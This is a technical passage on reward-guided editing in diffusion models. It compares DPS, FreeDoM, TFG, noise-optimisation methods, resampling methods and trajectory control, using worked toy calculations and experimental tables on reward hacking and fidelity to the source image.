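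When $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and the noisy state is $x_t=0.5$, the right-hand image has a probability of about 80%. The posterior mean is $\tanh(\sqrt2\,x_t)\approx0.61$, which scores 0.63, and the training-free gradient is about −1.08. If we ignore the sampler's ordinary step, guidance with $\rho_t=0.3$ moves $x_t$ from 0.5 to about 0.17 and raises the score of the posterior mean to 0.94.

The exact term is zero, because $e^{r(x_1)/\beta}=1$ for both images the generator can make. Guidance has therefore raised a score that no finished image can have. A second push of the same kind moves $x_t$ to about −0.02, and a noiseless sampler started there ends at the left-hand image. If the photograph being edited had the post on the right, guidance has moved the post across the wall without raising the final reward.

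Real preference rewards depend heavily on fine detail, which the posterior mean lacks early in sampling. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why guided edits often had severe structural damage.

Loss-guided diffusion (LGD, 2023) tries to approximate the exact term by adding Gaussian noise to the posterior mean many times, scoring each noisy copy and averaging the exponentials of the scores. Shen and colleagues argue that this works in one dimension but fails for images. In a 512×512 image, a noise vector with standard deviation $\tau$ per coordinate has a length of about $887\tau$, and almost never differs from that by more than a few $\tau$. The copies therefore all lie on a thin shell around the posterior mean. They look like the same blurry image with static added, whereas the possible clean images are sharp.

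*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in practice. With 100 noisy copies per estimate, LGD gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an average aesthetic score of 5.224, compared with 5.367 without guidance. The researchers were testing LGD as a competitor to their own method and may not have chosen its best settings, but slightly poor settings would not easily explain a score below the unguided one.

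### What DPS, FreeDoM and TFG add

DPS (diffusion posterior sampling) is the basic procedure above, with one gradient for each sampling step. FreeDoM and TFG add extra operations to it.

FreeDoM repeats steps. After moving from $x_t$ to the cleaner state $x_{t'}$, it adds fresh random noise to return to the earlier noise level,

$$x_t\leftarrow\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t'}}}\;x_{t'}+\sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t'}}}\;\epsilon,$$

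and then takes the guided step again. This is called time travel. According to Pan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method*, it reduces the artifacts that can appear when guidance is added directly to the sampler. Each repeat gives the generator another chance to turn the altered state into a plausible image.

TFG (training-free guidance) combines repeated steps with two further operations. First, it makes several small updates to the posterior mean itself,

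$$\hat x_1\leftarrow\hat x_1+\mu_t\,\nabla_{\hat x_1}r(\hat x_1),$$

and carries the change over to the next noisy state. These inner updates skip the matrix $J$, so they are gradient ascent on an estimated image and lose the generator's protection against speckle. Later sampling steps may remove some of that speckle. Second, TFG adds a little noise to the posterior mean before scoring it, which smooths the reward. Chang and colleagues used four inner updates per step and a noise scale of 0.1.

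The extra operations take time. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an edit took 14.8 seconds with DPS, 23.1 with FreeDoM and 37.3 with TFG.

All three methods require a choice of guidance scale, and a value that suits one reward may not suit another. For DPS, Chang and colleagues used $\rho_t=1$ for a classifier's logit, 3 for ImageReward, 15 for a style reward and 40 for CLIP similarity. Part of this range reflects the rewards' different units. When they raised the scale too far, the images became oversaturated and their structure broke down, and extra guidance steps could lower the target reward. The gradient is computed from the reward of the posterior mean, so stronger guidance may not improve the reward of the finished image.

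### From generation to editing

To edit a photograph with any of these methods, the editor inverts it to a noisy state $x_T$ and then runs guided sampling forwards from there. Inversion depth is the share of the sampling steps that the editor inverts. At a depth of 0.7 in a 50-step sampler, the editor runs 35 steps backwards and then 35 guided steps forwards.

The inversion depth determines how much of the image can change under guidance. A shallow inversion leaves the layout almost fixed, so the reward can alter only details. A deep inversion allows new shapes and layouts, but the state contains much less of the photograph. Chang and colleagues note that a depth of 0.7 in Stable Diffusion 3's 28-step sampler corresponds to $T\approx0.15$. Because this model interpolates linearly between noise and image, the state at that depth is about 15% image and 85% noise by weight.

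Even at that depth, a noiseless sampler without guidance recovers the photograph, up to numerical error. The source is therefore still present in $x_T$, encoded in the particular pattern of noise, and guidance disturbs that pattern. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the guided state and the state on the photograph's own path. To first order,

$$\delta_{t'}\approx A_t\,\delta_t+\rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_1(x_t)),$$

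where $A_t$ is the derivative of the sampler's ordinary step. The difference starts at zero and receives a new push at every step. A method that protected the source would need a term such as $-c\,\delta_t$, with $c$ positive, to shrink the difference again. DPS, FreeDoM and TFG have no such term, since their designers built them to generate images from random noise.

The generator doesn't provide this correction either. It moves the state towards images that are typical given its current position, so the result can be realistic and still lose the source. In the example of the two posts, once the state has crossed zero, the generator completes a sharp image of the wrong post.

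FreeDoM's repeats add a second kind of loss, because each one replaces part of the photograph's noise pattern with random noise. If the sampler repeats every step once between $T$ and the finished image, the factors by which the repeats scale the state multiply to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, the same factor that scales a clean photograph when random noise is added to take it to time $T$. The two procedures aren't equivalent, because the generator denoises between repeats, but the repeats still add a lot of fresh noise. This fits Chang and colleagues' user study, in which participants rated FreeDoM lowest for faithfulness to the source.

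Inversion depth can also distort a comparison between editing methods. Chang and colleagues used a depth of 0.7 for DPS, FreeDoM and TFG in their Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments but 0.5 for their own method, which by itself should favour their method on source fidelity. With Stable Diffusion 3, every method that used inversion had a depth of 0.7, and the guided methods still had higher LPIPS distances from the source.

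### Several steps instead of one

Symplectic Adjoint Guidance (SAG), from 2023, is meant to correct the blurred estimate. Pan and colleagues give the example of guiding a generator towards a particular person's face. If the one-step estimate is too blurry for a face-recognition network to extract accurate features, the network's gradient can't guide the sampler accurately towards that face.

SAG instead runs the sampler ahead from $x_t$ for $n$ coarse steps, usually four or five, and scores the clean image at the end. It then backpropagates the gradient through those steps to $x_t$, takes one guided step and repeats the process. With $n=1$, it reduces to FreeDoM.

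Ordinary backpropagation through several evaluations of a large generator needs a lot of memory, because it stores the intermediate results of every evaluation. SAG instead uses an adjoint method, which carries a vector $a=\partial L/\partial x$ backwards along the path, where $L$ is the loss that guidance lowers. Writing $x$ for the rescaled noisy state and $\epsilon$ for the predicted noise, each backward step is

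$$a_k=a_{k-1}-h_k\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}a_{k-1},$$

where $h_k$ is the step size and $k$ counts from the clean estimate back towards $x_t$. The standard adjoint method evaluates the derivative at slightly wrong states, and with only four or five steps the resulting error is large. The symplectic version uses the states from the forward run, so it reproduces the chain rule for those coarse steps.

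In the two-post example, a long enough noiseless run from $x_t=0.5$ ends at the sharp right-hand image, and a tiny change to $x_t$ doesn't alter where it ends, so the gradient is zero, which matches the exact term. But if the left-hand image scores 1 and the right-hand image scores 0, the exact term pushes the state to the left, because the left-hand image is possible and has a higher reward. The long run still ends at the right-hand image and gives no gradient. More steps therefore correct the error of scoring a blur, but they replace an average over many images with a single image.

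Chang and colleagues prove that the DPS gradient is also an adjoint, computed as if a single step led from $x_t$ to the finished image.

### Optimising the noise

Another approach avoids estimates of the finished image altogether. Write $M(z)$ for the image that the frozen sampler makes from noise $z$. The method generates the whole image, scores it, sends the gradient back through every sampling step and changes $z$:

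$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\,r(M(z)).$$

It then generates the image again from the new noise. The reward always scores a finished image, so the posterior mean causes no error, but each update requires a complete sampling run.

DOODL (2023) applied this to existing images by starting from the noise obtained through inversion and raising the CLIP or aesthetic score. Its invertible sampler recomputed intermediate states during the backward pass instead of storing them. ReNO applies the same idea to one-step image generators, so each update takes much less compute.

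The noise needs a constraint because the generator was trained only on Gaussian noise. A compressed image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 values, and random noise of that size has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling practically never produces anything close to it, so a generator given such an input has to extrapolate. ReNO therefore penalises unusual lengths using the log density of the length, which for noise with $d$ values is $(d-1)\log\|z\|-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ plus a constant.

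Tang and colleagues studied this problem in Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). They use a random sampler and optimise both the starting noise and the noise added at each of 50 steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives more than 800,000 adjustable values. It raises the reward faster than optimising only the starting noise. By the linear calculation for pixels, having so many adjustable values should also leave more room for adversarial changes.

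They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the reward has a shortcut, and the optimised images barely differ from ordinary samples. In the other, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the pretrained generator would not normally make the optimised images. Their example is a black duck that turned white under the brightness reward. They attribute this kind to noise that has drifted into regions random sampling almost never reaches.

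Their regulariser tests whether the noise still looks random. It cuts the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of length $k$, usually 2, and computes

$$M_1=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\|,\qquad M_2=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_iz_i^\top-I\Big\|.$$

$M_1$ is large if the values have drifted up or down together, and $M_2$ is large if their spread has changed or neighbouring values have become correlated. Standard inequalities limit how often random noise gives values this large. For the mean, the limit is

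$$p_1(M_1)=\min\big\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\big\},$$

and a similar formula gives $p_2(M_2)$. (The paper prints a maximum where the formula needs a minimum.) Since shuffling Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, the method also applies the test to random shuffles $\Pi z$, which can reveal patterns that one way of cutting would miss. The full objective is

$$r(M(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb E_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z))+\log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big],$$

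where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint.

The test is sensitive to simple drifts. If all 16,384 values rise by 0.05, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, $M_1$ is about 0.07 and $p_1$ falls to about 0.00007.

Tang and colleagues tested the regulariser in experiments that brightened black animals and darkened white ones. It slowed the optimisation slightly but kept the images closer to their prompts. Among images with nearly equal rewards, the unregularised ones were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour. The benefit was smaller with preference rewards. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the regulariser stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and hardly affected the speed.

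Noise can pass these tests and still be extremely unusual. Suppose the optimiser moves $z$ by a length of 10 along the reward's gradient, and the gradient's values have no simple pattern. Each value of $z$ changes by only about 0.08 on average, its total length rises from 128 to about 128.4, and the mean and covariance hardly change. But random noise lies that far along a given direction only about once in $10^{23}$ draws. The change is spread over many values, just as adversarial speckle is spread over many pixels, and a test of overall statistics isn't designed to detect it.

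*MIRA* argues that keeping the noise close to its starting point isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Tang and colleagues' theory assumes that the sampler responds smoothly to its noise, and they say that it does in practice. The two-post example shows how both can be true. Most small changes to the noisy state don't affect the final image, but one that crosses zero moves the post. So in editing, even a penalty on the distance from the photograph's inverted noise wouldn't guarantee source fidelity.

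*MIRA* therefore penalises a change in the output. It starts from the KL divergence between images made from the new noise $z$ and the original noise $z_0$, and replaces it with

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Big),$$

where $s$ is the score, the gradient of the log density that the generator estimates at each noisy state, and $\sigma_t$ comes from the noise schedule. This expression is a loose substitute. It can be negative, which a KL divergence can't, and it is zero for any two images whose totals happen to match.

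In its developers' tests, *MIRA* still worked better than DNO. Its images stayed closer to a set of 900 ordinary samples, at a distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO, as measured by CMMD, which compares sets of images. In a study, 100 people preferred *MIRA* to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons when both methods optimised the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.75% on SDXL with HPSv2 as the target. *MIRA* also beat ReNO in 63.35% of comparisons on a one-step generator. *MIRA* reached lower aesthetic scores than DNO, so some of its advantage may come from optimising less. Stopping DNO at the same reward would test this.

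### Weighting and resampling several candidates

Sequential Monte Carlo methods run several candidate images at once and use the reward to decide which ones to continue. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, describe the common version. Each candidate starts from random noise. At each step, the method draws a new state $x'$ from a Gaussian $m(x'\mid x)$, whose mean it has shifted along the training-free gradient. It then gives the candidate a weight:

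$$w=\frac{q(x'\mid x)}{m(x'\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\hat x_1(x'))-r(\hat x_1(x))}{\beta}\right).$$

The fraction lowers the weight of a move that guidance made much more likely than the pretrained sampler would have. The exponential raises the weight when the estimated reward improves. Finally, the method resamples the candidates in proportion to their weights. If four candidates have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, it keeps, on average, two copies of the first, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others.

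The weights still use the posterior mean, but they can correct its errors. If the initial weight is $e^{r(\hat x_1)/\beta}$, the intermediate scores cancel when we multiply the weights along a path, which leaves $e^{r(x_1)/\beta}$ for the finished image. The method therefore samples exactly from $p^*$ with infinitely many candidates. In the two-post example, a candidate near the blurred average gains weight early and loses it as its image becomes sharp. With only a handful of candidates, resampling may discard the better ones before that happens.

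Kim, Kim and Park introduced a version called DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025). DAS multiplies the reward by a factor that changes during sampling (a tempering schedule), so the early, blurred estimates can have less influence on which candidates are kept.

Oh and colleagues argue that this can't fix a run whose starting noises are all poor. If only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random noises have estimates in the high-reward region, and the reward there is high enough, then the KL divergence between the ideal starting distribution and random noise is at least of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with that divergence, so in the simplest case it is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If one noise in 10,000 is suitable, eight candidates have about a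 0.08% chance of including one. A prompt that requires an unusual layout, such as a person on top of a car, can cause this problem.

Their method, PATHS, searches for better starting noise before the candidates begin. It runs several random searches at different temperatures, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divides the reward by the temperature. Hot searches can cross regions of low reward, while cold ones stay near good noises. The method regularly proposes to swap the states of neighbouring searches. If the colder search is at temperature $T_1$ with state $x$ and the hotter one is at $T_2$ with state $y$, it accepts the swap with probability

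$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left[\frac1\beta\Big(\frac1{T_1}-\frac1{T_2}\Big)\big(r(\hat x_1(y))-r(\hat x_1(x))\big)\right]\right\}.$$

The colder search therefore always accepts a state with a higher estimated reward and sometimes accepts one with a lower estimate. Oh and colleagues report better alignment with PATHS than with DAS on tasks that specify an image's layout or the number of objects, especially for complex prompts. But PATHS scores estimates made from pure noise, where they are most blurred, so it may favour noise whose average image scores well. It should work better with generators that use few steps, since their early estimates are more reliable.

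*MIRA* compares its noise optimisation method with DAS, a resampling method, at equal computing time. On 45 animal prompts, MIRA won 37.78% of comparisons (17 of 45) when the target was the aesthetic score, 77.78% when it was darkness and 80% when it was brightness. DAS used eight candidates and 23.9 GB of memory, while MIRA used 8.97 GB. The results suggest that resampling works well when ordinary samples already include good images, and less well when the reward favours something rare. With only 45 prompts, though, the aesthetic result could easily be chance.

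Samples found by search can also be used as training data. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) collects high-reward samples at test time and then trains the generator on them, which avoids repeating the search for every image. The method doesn't need the reward's gradient, and the paper attributes over-optimisation partly to that gradient's brittleness.

None of these resampling weights depends on a source image. If an editor starts every candidate from the same inverted photograph and adds random noise during sampling, the candidates drift apart, and the method keeps those with the highest estimated rewards even if they no longer resemble the photograph.

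Better sampling doesn't remove reward hacking either, because the target is still $p^*$. In the earlier three-image example, the pretrained generator makes the adversarial image once in 10,000 samples, so generating 50 images and keeping the highest-scoring one produces it only 0.5% of the time. A perfect sampler for $p^*$ at $\beta=0.5$ would produce it 91% of the time. A small, unguided search can therefore look safe because it misses the reward's worst errors, which a better search is more likely to find.

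## Controlling the whole sampling trajectory from the source image

DPS, FreeDoM and TFG adjust the sample at each step using only an estimate of the finished image. Chang and colleagues instead start with the complete path from an inverted noisy state to the source photograph and revise all of its steps together. They always compute the reward on a finished image, and they penalize the revisions so that the path moves no further than the gain in reward justifies.

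### The objective

Let $b(x_t,t)$ be the generator's drift, the direction in which it would normally move the state $x_t$. Inverting the photograph $x^{\text{src}}$ gives a noisy state $x_T$ and the path from there back to the photograph. The method keeps $x_T$ fixed and adds a control $u_t$ at every later time:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=b(x_t,t)+u_t.$$

It then looks for the controls that minimise

$$\frac12\int_T^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt-w\,r(x_1),$$

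where $x_1$ is the image at the end of the controlled path and $w$ is the reward weight. The integral measures the total effort of the control. With no control, the effort is zero and the sampler returns the photograph.

Adjoint Matching uses the same kind of objective to tune a whole generator. The method in this section keeps the generator's weights frozen and optimizes only a sequence of controls for one photograph.

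### The adjoint state and the three conditions

To choose a control at time $t$, we need to know how a small push at that moment would change the finished image's reward. For each value in $x_t$, the adjoint state $p_t$ gives the rate at which $-w\,r(x_1)$ changes when we nudge that value and keep the current controls for the rest of the path. A negative rate means that raising the value would raise the reward.

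Pontryagin's Maximum Principle, a standard theorem of control theory, gives three conditions that the best path must satisfy:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx_t}{dt}&=b(x_t,t)+u_t, & x_T&\ \text{fixed},\\
\frac{dp_t}{dt}&=-\left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}p_t, & p_1&=-w\,\nabla r(x_1),\\
u_t&=-p_t.
\end{aligned}$$

In the top line, the path follows the generator's drift plus the control. The middle line is the chain rule in continuous time, which carries the reward's gradient from the finished image back to every earlier state. The bottom line comes from minimising $\frac12\|u_t\|^2+p_t\cdot u_t$, the control's effort plus its effect on the final loss. At the minimum, a slightly stronger control would increase the effort term by as much as it reduced the final loss.

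The conditions are circular because the controls depend on the adjoint states, which depend on the finished image, which depends on the controls. Chang and colleagues therefore solve the conditions by repeated correction.

### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm starts with every control at zero, so the current path ends at the source photograph. Each round has four steps:

1. The reward network scores the final image, and its gradient gives $p_1=-w\nabla r(x_1)$.
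2. A backward pass carries this gradient through the sampling steps, from the last to the first, and stores $p_t$ at each one.
3. Each control moves part of the way towards its target value $-p_t$:

$$u_t\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,u_t+\eta\,(-p_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

4. The sampler runs forwards again from the same $x_T$ with the new controls, which gives a new path and a new final image.

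Chang and colleagues ran 20 rounds with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 15 with Stable Diffusion 3. The reward must be differentiable because the backward pass starts from its gradient.

In *Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had already derived the same control update for flow-matching models in different notation. They prove that the objective never gets worse between rounds if the learning rate is small enough and the generator, the reward and their derivatives don't change too abruptly.

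### Why one round isn't enough

A generator with a single adjustable number shows what the repetition does. Suppose that images differ only in brightness, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The photograph has brightness 0, and the reward $r(x)=-(x-1)^2$ is highest at brightness 1. Take a flow-matching model with $T=0$ and $w=1$. A small push at time $t$ then changes the final brightness by the size of the push times

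$$J_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}}.$$

At the photograph, the reward's slope is 2, so the target control at each time is $2J_t$. Applying all these controls in full moves the final brightness to

$$\int_0^1 J_t\cdot 2J_t\,dt=\pi\approx3.14,$$

more than three times as far as the reward's favourite value. The overshoot happens because each push was computed as if it were the only one. Another full-strength round would swing the brightness to about −6.7.

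With a learning rate of 0.2, the final brightness is 0.63 after one round, 0.74 after two and 0.755 after three. It settles at $\pi/(1+\pi)\approx0.76$, where the effort needed to increase the reward further would outweigh the gain.

Chang and colleagues found the same problem with real images. A single round left significant artifacts because the controls computed for the original path were no longer optimal once the states had changed. Once there were enough rounds for the path to converge, the exact number had little effect on the result. The number of rounds therefore determines how closely the method approaches the solution set by the reward weight.

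In the brightness example, the solution is 0.24 with $w=0.1$ and 0.97 with $w=10$. This one weight controls the strength of the whole edit, and the adjoint states divide it among the steps, so the steps don't need separate guidance scales. But the weight still needs tuning for each reward. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chang and colleagues used 50 for a classifier's logit, 200 for style, 500 for ImageReward and 1,000 for CLIP similarity.

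Inversion depth limits how much the controls can change the image. With $w=1$, starting at $T=0.5$ instead of $T=0$ lowers the final brightness from 0.76 to 0.61, and starting at $T=0.9$ lowers it to 0.18. A later start leaves the controls less time to act, so the same change requires more control effort.

### DPS as the one-step case

A short calculation by Chang and colleagues shows why the DPS gradient is a one-step adjoint. Suppose the sampler jumps straight from $x_t$ to the posterior mean $\hat x_1(x_t)$. The adjoint state at the end of this path is $-w\nabla r(\hat x_1)$. Carrying it back through the single step means multiplying by the transposed matrix of derivatives of $\hat x_1$ with respect to $x_t$:

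$$p_t=-w\left(\frac{\partial\hat x_1}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla r(\hat x_1)=-w\,\nabla_{x_t}r\big(\hat x_1(x_t)\big).$$

The control $-p_t$ is therefore the DPS guidance term with scale $w$. DPS also never revises the guidance at earlier steps based on where the trajectory ended.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) independently reach the same result in *How to Guide Your Flow* and place another approximation between the two. At each state, they compute where the generator would end up without further pushes, and take the reward's gradient from there. They find this endpoint with a flow map, a network trained to jump to the end of the generator's path in one evaluation. The difference between this control and the optimal one shrinks with the square of the reward weight when guidance is weak, but the future pushes it ignores become important when guidance is strong. In the brightness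 example, this control ends at $1-e^{-\pi}\approx0.96$, compared with the optimum of 0.76.

In a comparison of style transfers, DPS failed to pick up the reference style, while the flow-map version adopted it and kept the content. This supports the view that scoring a blurred estimate is a weakness of DPS, though the comparison used generated images rather than edited photographs.

### What remains if the generator does nothing

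Chang and colleagues attribute their method's resistance to reward hacking to optimising the whole path, but they don't separate the effects of the control cost, the generator and the fixed starting state. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, shows what each can contribute.

Set the drift $b$ to zero. Without control the state never moves, so $x_T$ is the photograph itself, and a controlled path ends at

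$$y=x^{\text{src}}+\int_T^1u_t\,dt.$$

Of all the controls that reach a given image $y$, the cheapest is a constant push, $u_t=(y-x^{\text{src}})/(1-T)$. Its effort is $\|y-x^{\text{src}}\|^2/2(1-T)$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_y\ \left[w\,r(y)-\frac{\|y-x^{\text{src}}\|^2}{2(1-T)}\right].$$

This is ordinary optimisation of the pixels with a penalty on the squared distance from the source. The reward gained from small adversarial changes easily exceeds that penalty. Changing all 786,432 values of a 512×512 image by one grey level gives a squared distance of about 12.1, and at $T=0.5$ the penalty is also about 12.1. With a reward weight of 500, the change improves the objective if it raises the reward by more than 0.024. In the earlier linear example, an invisible pattern of this size raised the reward by 3.1.

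The control cost alone therefore offers little protection against adversarial images. Any substantial protection has to come from the generator, whose derivatives reshape the reward's gradient during the backward pass. In models such as Stable Diffusion, the gradient also passes through the decoder, which contributes to this protection.

### How much the generator filters out

We can measure the filtering exactly when the pretrained images follow a Gaussian distribution. For a direction in which these images have standard deviation $\sigma$, the least effort that changes the final image by a distance $d$ is

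$$\frac{d^2}{2K(\sigma)},\qquad K(\sigma)=\sigma\arctan\!\left(\frac{1-T}{\sigma T}\right),$$

for a flow-matching model. Without drift, $K$ equals $1-T$ in every direction. If the reward is linear with slope $g$ in that direction, the best edit moves the image by $wK(\sigma)g$.

Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 1, a fine speckle pattern has one of 0.01, and the reward is equally steep in both. Without the drift, the best edit moves the image equally far in each. With the drift, it moves the image about 50 times as far in brightness as in speckle at $T=0.5$, and about 100 times as far at $T=0$. The generator therefore suppresses speckle, but a KL penalty would suppress it much more, with a ratio of 10,000. Real generators and rewards are more complex, so these figures only indicate which changes the filter affects most.

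Huang and colleagues prove a more general version for an idealised generator. If all its images lie on a smooth surface, the backward pass removes every part of the reward's gradient that points away from that surface at the final image. They also ran their method with and without the generator's derivatives. For a mixture of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP, leaving out the derivatives gave higher rewards but visible artifacts. At the same number of network evaluations, the GenEval score was 0.800 with the derivatives and 0.766 without. When the reward was closeness to a blurred or incomplete photograph, the version without derivatives did about as well. This filtering appears to matter most for the learned rewards that are easiest to exploit.

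The filter is weak near the end of sampling. As $t$ approaches 1, little of the path remains, so $J_t$ approaches 1 and the reward's gradient passes through almost unchanged. By the Gaussian formula, if control starts at $T=0.5$ and stops at $t=0.9$ instead of continuing to the finished image, the edit changes speckle about 95% less but brightness only 14% less.

Chang and colleagues apply control until the end of sampling. Huang and colleagues found that stopping guidance at $t=0.25$ consistently improved GenEval accuracy with preference rewards, while continuing to the end produced artifacts. They attribute this to the loss of variety that strong guidance causes. Stopping early also weakens the optimisation overall, so their result doesn't show that the last steps are especially harmful. Testing trajectory control with different stopping times, at the same final reward, would show whether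 they are.

Like a KL penalty, the filter does little against a reward that measures the wrong quality, such as one that favours vivid colour.

### What holds the edit to the source

No term in the objective compares the edited image with the photograph. Source fidelity depends on starting from the photograph's own noisy state and on the cost of leaving its path. The cost does set a limit. Using no control is always an option, so any better solution satisfies

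$$\frac12\int_T^1\|u_t\|^2dt\le w\big[r(x_1)-r(x^{\text{src}})\big].$$

If the drift has Lipschitz constant $M$, then a push can grow by a factor of at most $e^{M(1-T)}$ by the end of sampling, which gives

$$\|x_1-x^{\text{src}}\|\le e^{M(1-T)}\sqrt{2(1-T)\,w\,\big[r(x_1)-r(x^{\text{src}})\big]}.$$

With $T=0.5$, $w=500$ and a reward gain of 1, the square root is about 22, compared with a length of about 128 for random noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressed space. If $M$ is 4, the limit rises to about 165 and guarantees almost nothing. The method preserves the source image well only if the generator doesn't greatly amplify small pushes along the chosen path.

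This still gives more protection than a KL penalty. In the earlier portrait example, trajectory control would start on the sitter's path, so reaching the smiling stranger would usually take more effort than reaching the smiling sitter. But with a weight of 500, the stranger's 0.1 higher reward offsets 50 extra units of effort, so the edit may still replace the sitter if doing so takes less than that.

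Wang and colleagues address this by subtracting a distance between the original and edited images from the final reward. On portraits edited to look sad or angry or to have curly hair, their method gave an LPIPS of 0.207, compared with 0.302 for FlowGrad, an older method that doesn't penalize control. This comparison can't separate the effect of the distance term from that of the control penalty. *FlowAlign* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a method for text-driven editing, also adds a source-similarity term at the end of the path. Such a term protects against changing the sitter or losing the background, but a plain squared distance would still permit faint adversarial patterns, as the zero-drift calculation shows.

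### Starting paths with and without noise

The method needs an initial path that ends at the photograph. Chang and colleagues describe two ways to get one and use deterministic inversion in their main experiments.

The alternative starts from the photograph and adds random noise one step at a time until it reaches $x_T$. Running the generator forwards from there would not normally recover the photograph, so the method records the difference at each step between the state on the noisy path and the state that the generator predicts:

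$$B_t=x_{t'}-\hat x_{t'\mid t}.$$

The sampler adds the same $B_t$ at the same step in every later run, so with no control it reproduces the photograph exactly. The recorded noise doesn't change between rounds, so the path remains deterministic and the same three conditions apply. Different random noise gives a different path to the same photograph, so a user can make several edits with the same settings.

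Chang and colleagues found this stochastic variant more sensitive to its settings and more likely to degrade the image. The variant assumes that the photograph is a typical sample from the pretrained generator. If the generator can't account for some detail, that detail ends up in $B_t$, which then no longer resembles random noise. The problem may grow as the edit proceeds, because the sampler keeps adding the recorded differences to states they were not computed for.

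The degradation was worst in flow-matching models. The noise level of these models in this variant is $\sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$, which is about 0.5 at $t=0.9$ but 3.4 at $t=0.15$, the starting point that Chang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3.

### A local solution

The best path must satisfy the three conditions, but a path that is far from the best can satisfy them too. Wang and colleagues write that their algorithm converges to the global optimum, but a guarantee that the objective never gets worse doesn't prove this.

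The earlier two-post example is a counterexample. Suppose the photograph shows the right-hand post and only the left-hand image earns a reward, of 1. As before, small pushes to the noisy states don't change the final image, so the adjoint states there are zero. Zero control then satisfies all the conditions, and the algorithm stops in its first round. A larger push across the middle would earn $w$, which justifies the push if $w$ is large enough, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

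*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) proves a similar result for guidance during generation. It considers two equally likely groups of images and a reward that penalises one group by a fixed amount. When the penalty is large, exact sampling from the reward-weighted distribution would produce an image from the unpenalised group almost every time. Guidance that estimates the reward from a finite number of sampled images does so only half the time, because the reward has no slope within either group. Running guidance $n$ times and keeping the highest-scoring result raises the probability to $1-2^{-n}$, or about 94% for four runs.

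A local solution can help preserve the source image. An edit that can't reach a distant high-reward image is less likely to replace the sitter or move the post, but it may also fail to make a large change that the user wants. An editor could use the stochastic variant to try several starting paths and keep the edit with the highest reward, but this stronger search increases the risk of reward hacking.

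## What the editing experiments measured

Chang and colleagues compared trajectory control with gradient ascent on the pixels and with DPS, FreeDoM and TFG, each starting from an inverted image. They set four tasks and edited 300 images for each:

| Task | Images edited | Target reward | Held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Images generated from prompts released with ImageReward | ImageReward | HPSv2, CLIPScore, LAION aesthetic score |
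| Style transfer | Generated images from Pick-a-Pic | Small Gram-matrix distance to a reference picture | CLIP and DINO similarity to the reference |
| Counterfactual | ImageNet photographs | A robust classifier's logit for a similar class | CLIPScore for the new class |
| Text-guided | Portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection | CLIP similarity to a description such as "A smiling man." | ImageReward, HPSv2 |

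DINO is an image network trained without captions or labels. The goal of the counterfactual task is to change a classifier's decision while changing the picture as little as possible.

The editing experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 without text prompts, so only the reward steered each edit. On both generators, trajectory control beat the three guided samplers on every measure in every task. Gradient ascent often scored better than trajectory control, which makes that comparison less simple.

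### A hacked image that stays close to its source

These are the average scores for the human-preference task on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward is the target, and LPIPS and CLIP-I compare each edit with its source:

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | LPIPS (lower is closer) | CLIP-I (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited source | 0.154 | 0.2385 | 0.2887 | 6.05 | 0 | 1 |
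| Gradient ascent | 1.909 | 0.2247 | 0.2877 | 5.58 | 0.147 | 0.920 |
| DPS | 1.599 | 0.2323 | 0.2650 | 5.83 | 0.288 | 0.851 |
| FreeDoM | 1.600 | 0.2226 | 0.2356 | 5.50 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| TFG | 1.705 | 0.2362 | 0.2727 | 5.63 | 0.293 | 0.840 |
| Trajectory control | 1.891 | 0.2526 | 0.2904 | 6.11 | 0.172 | 0.924 |

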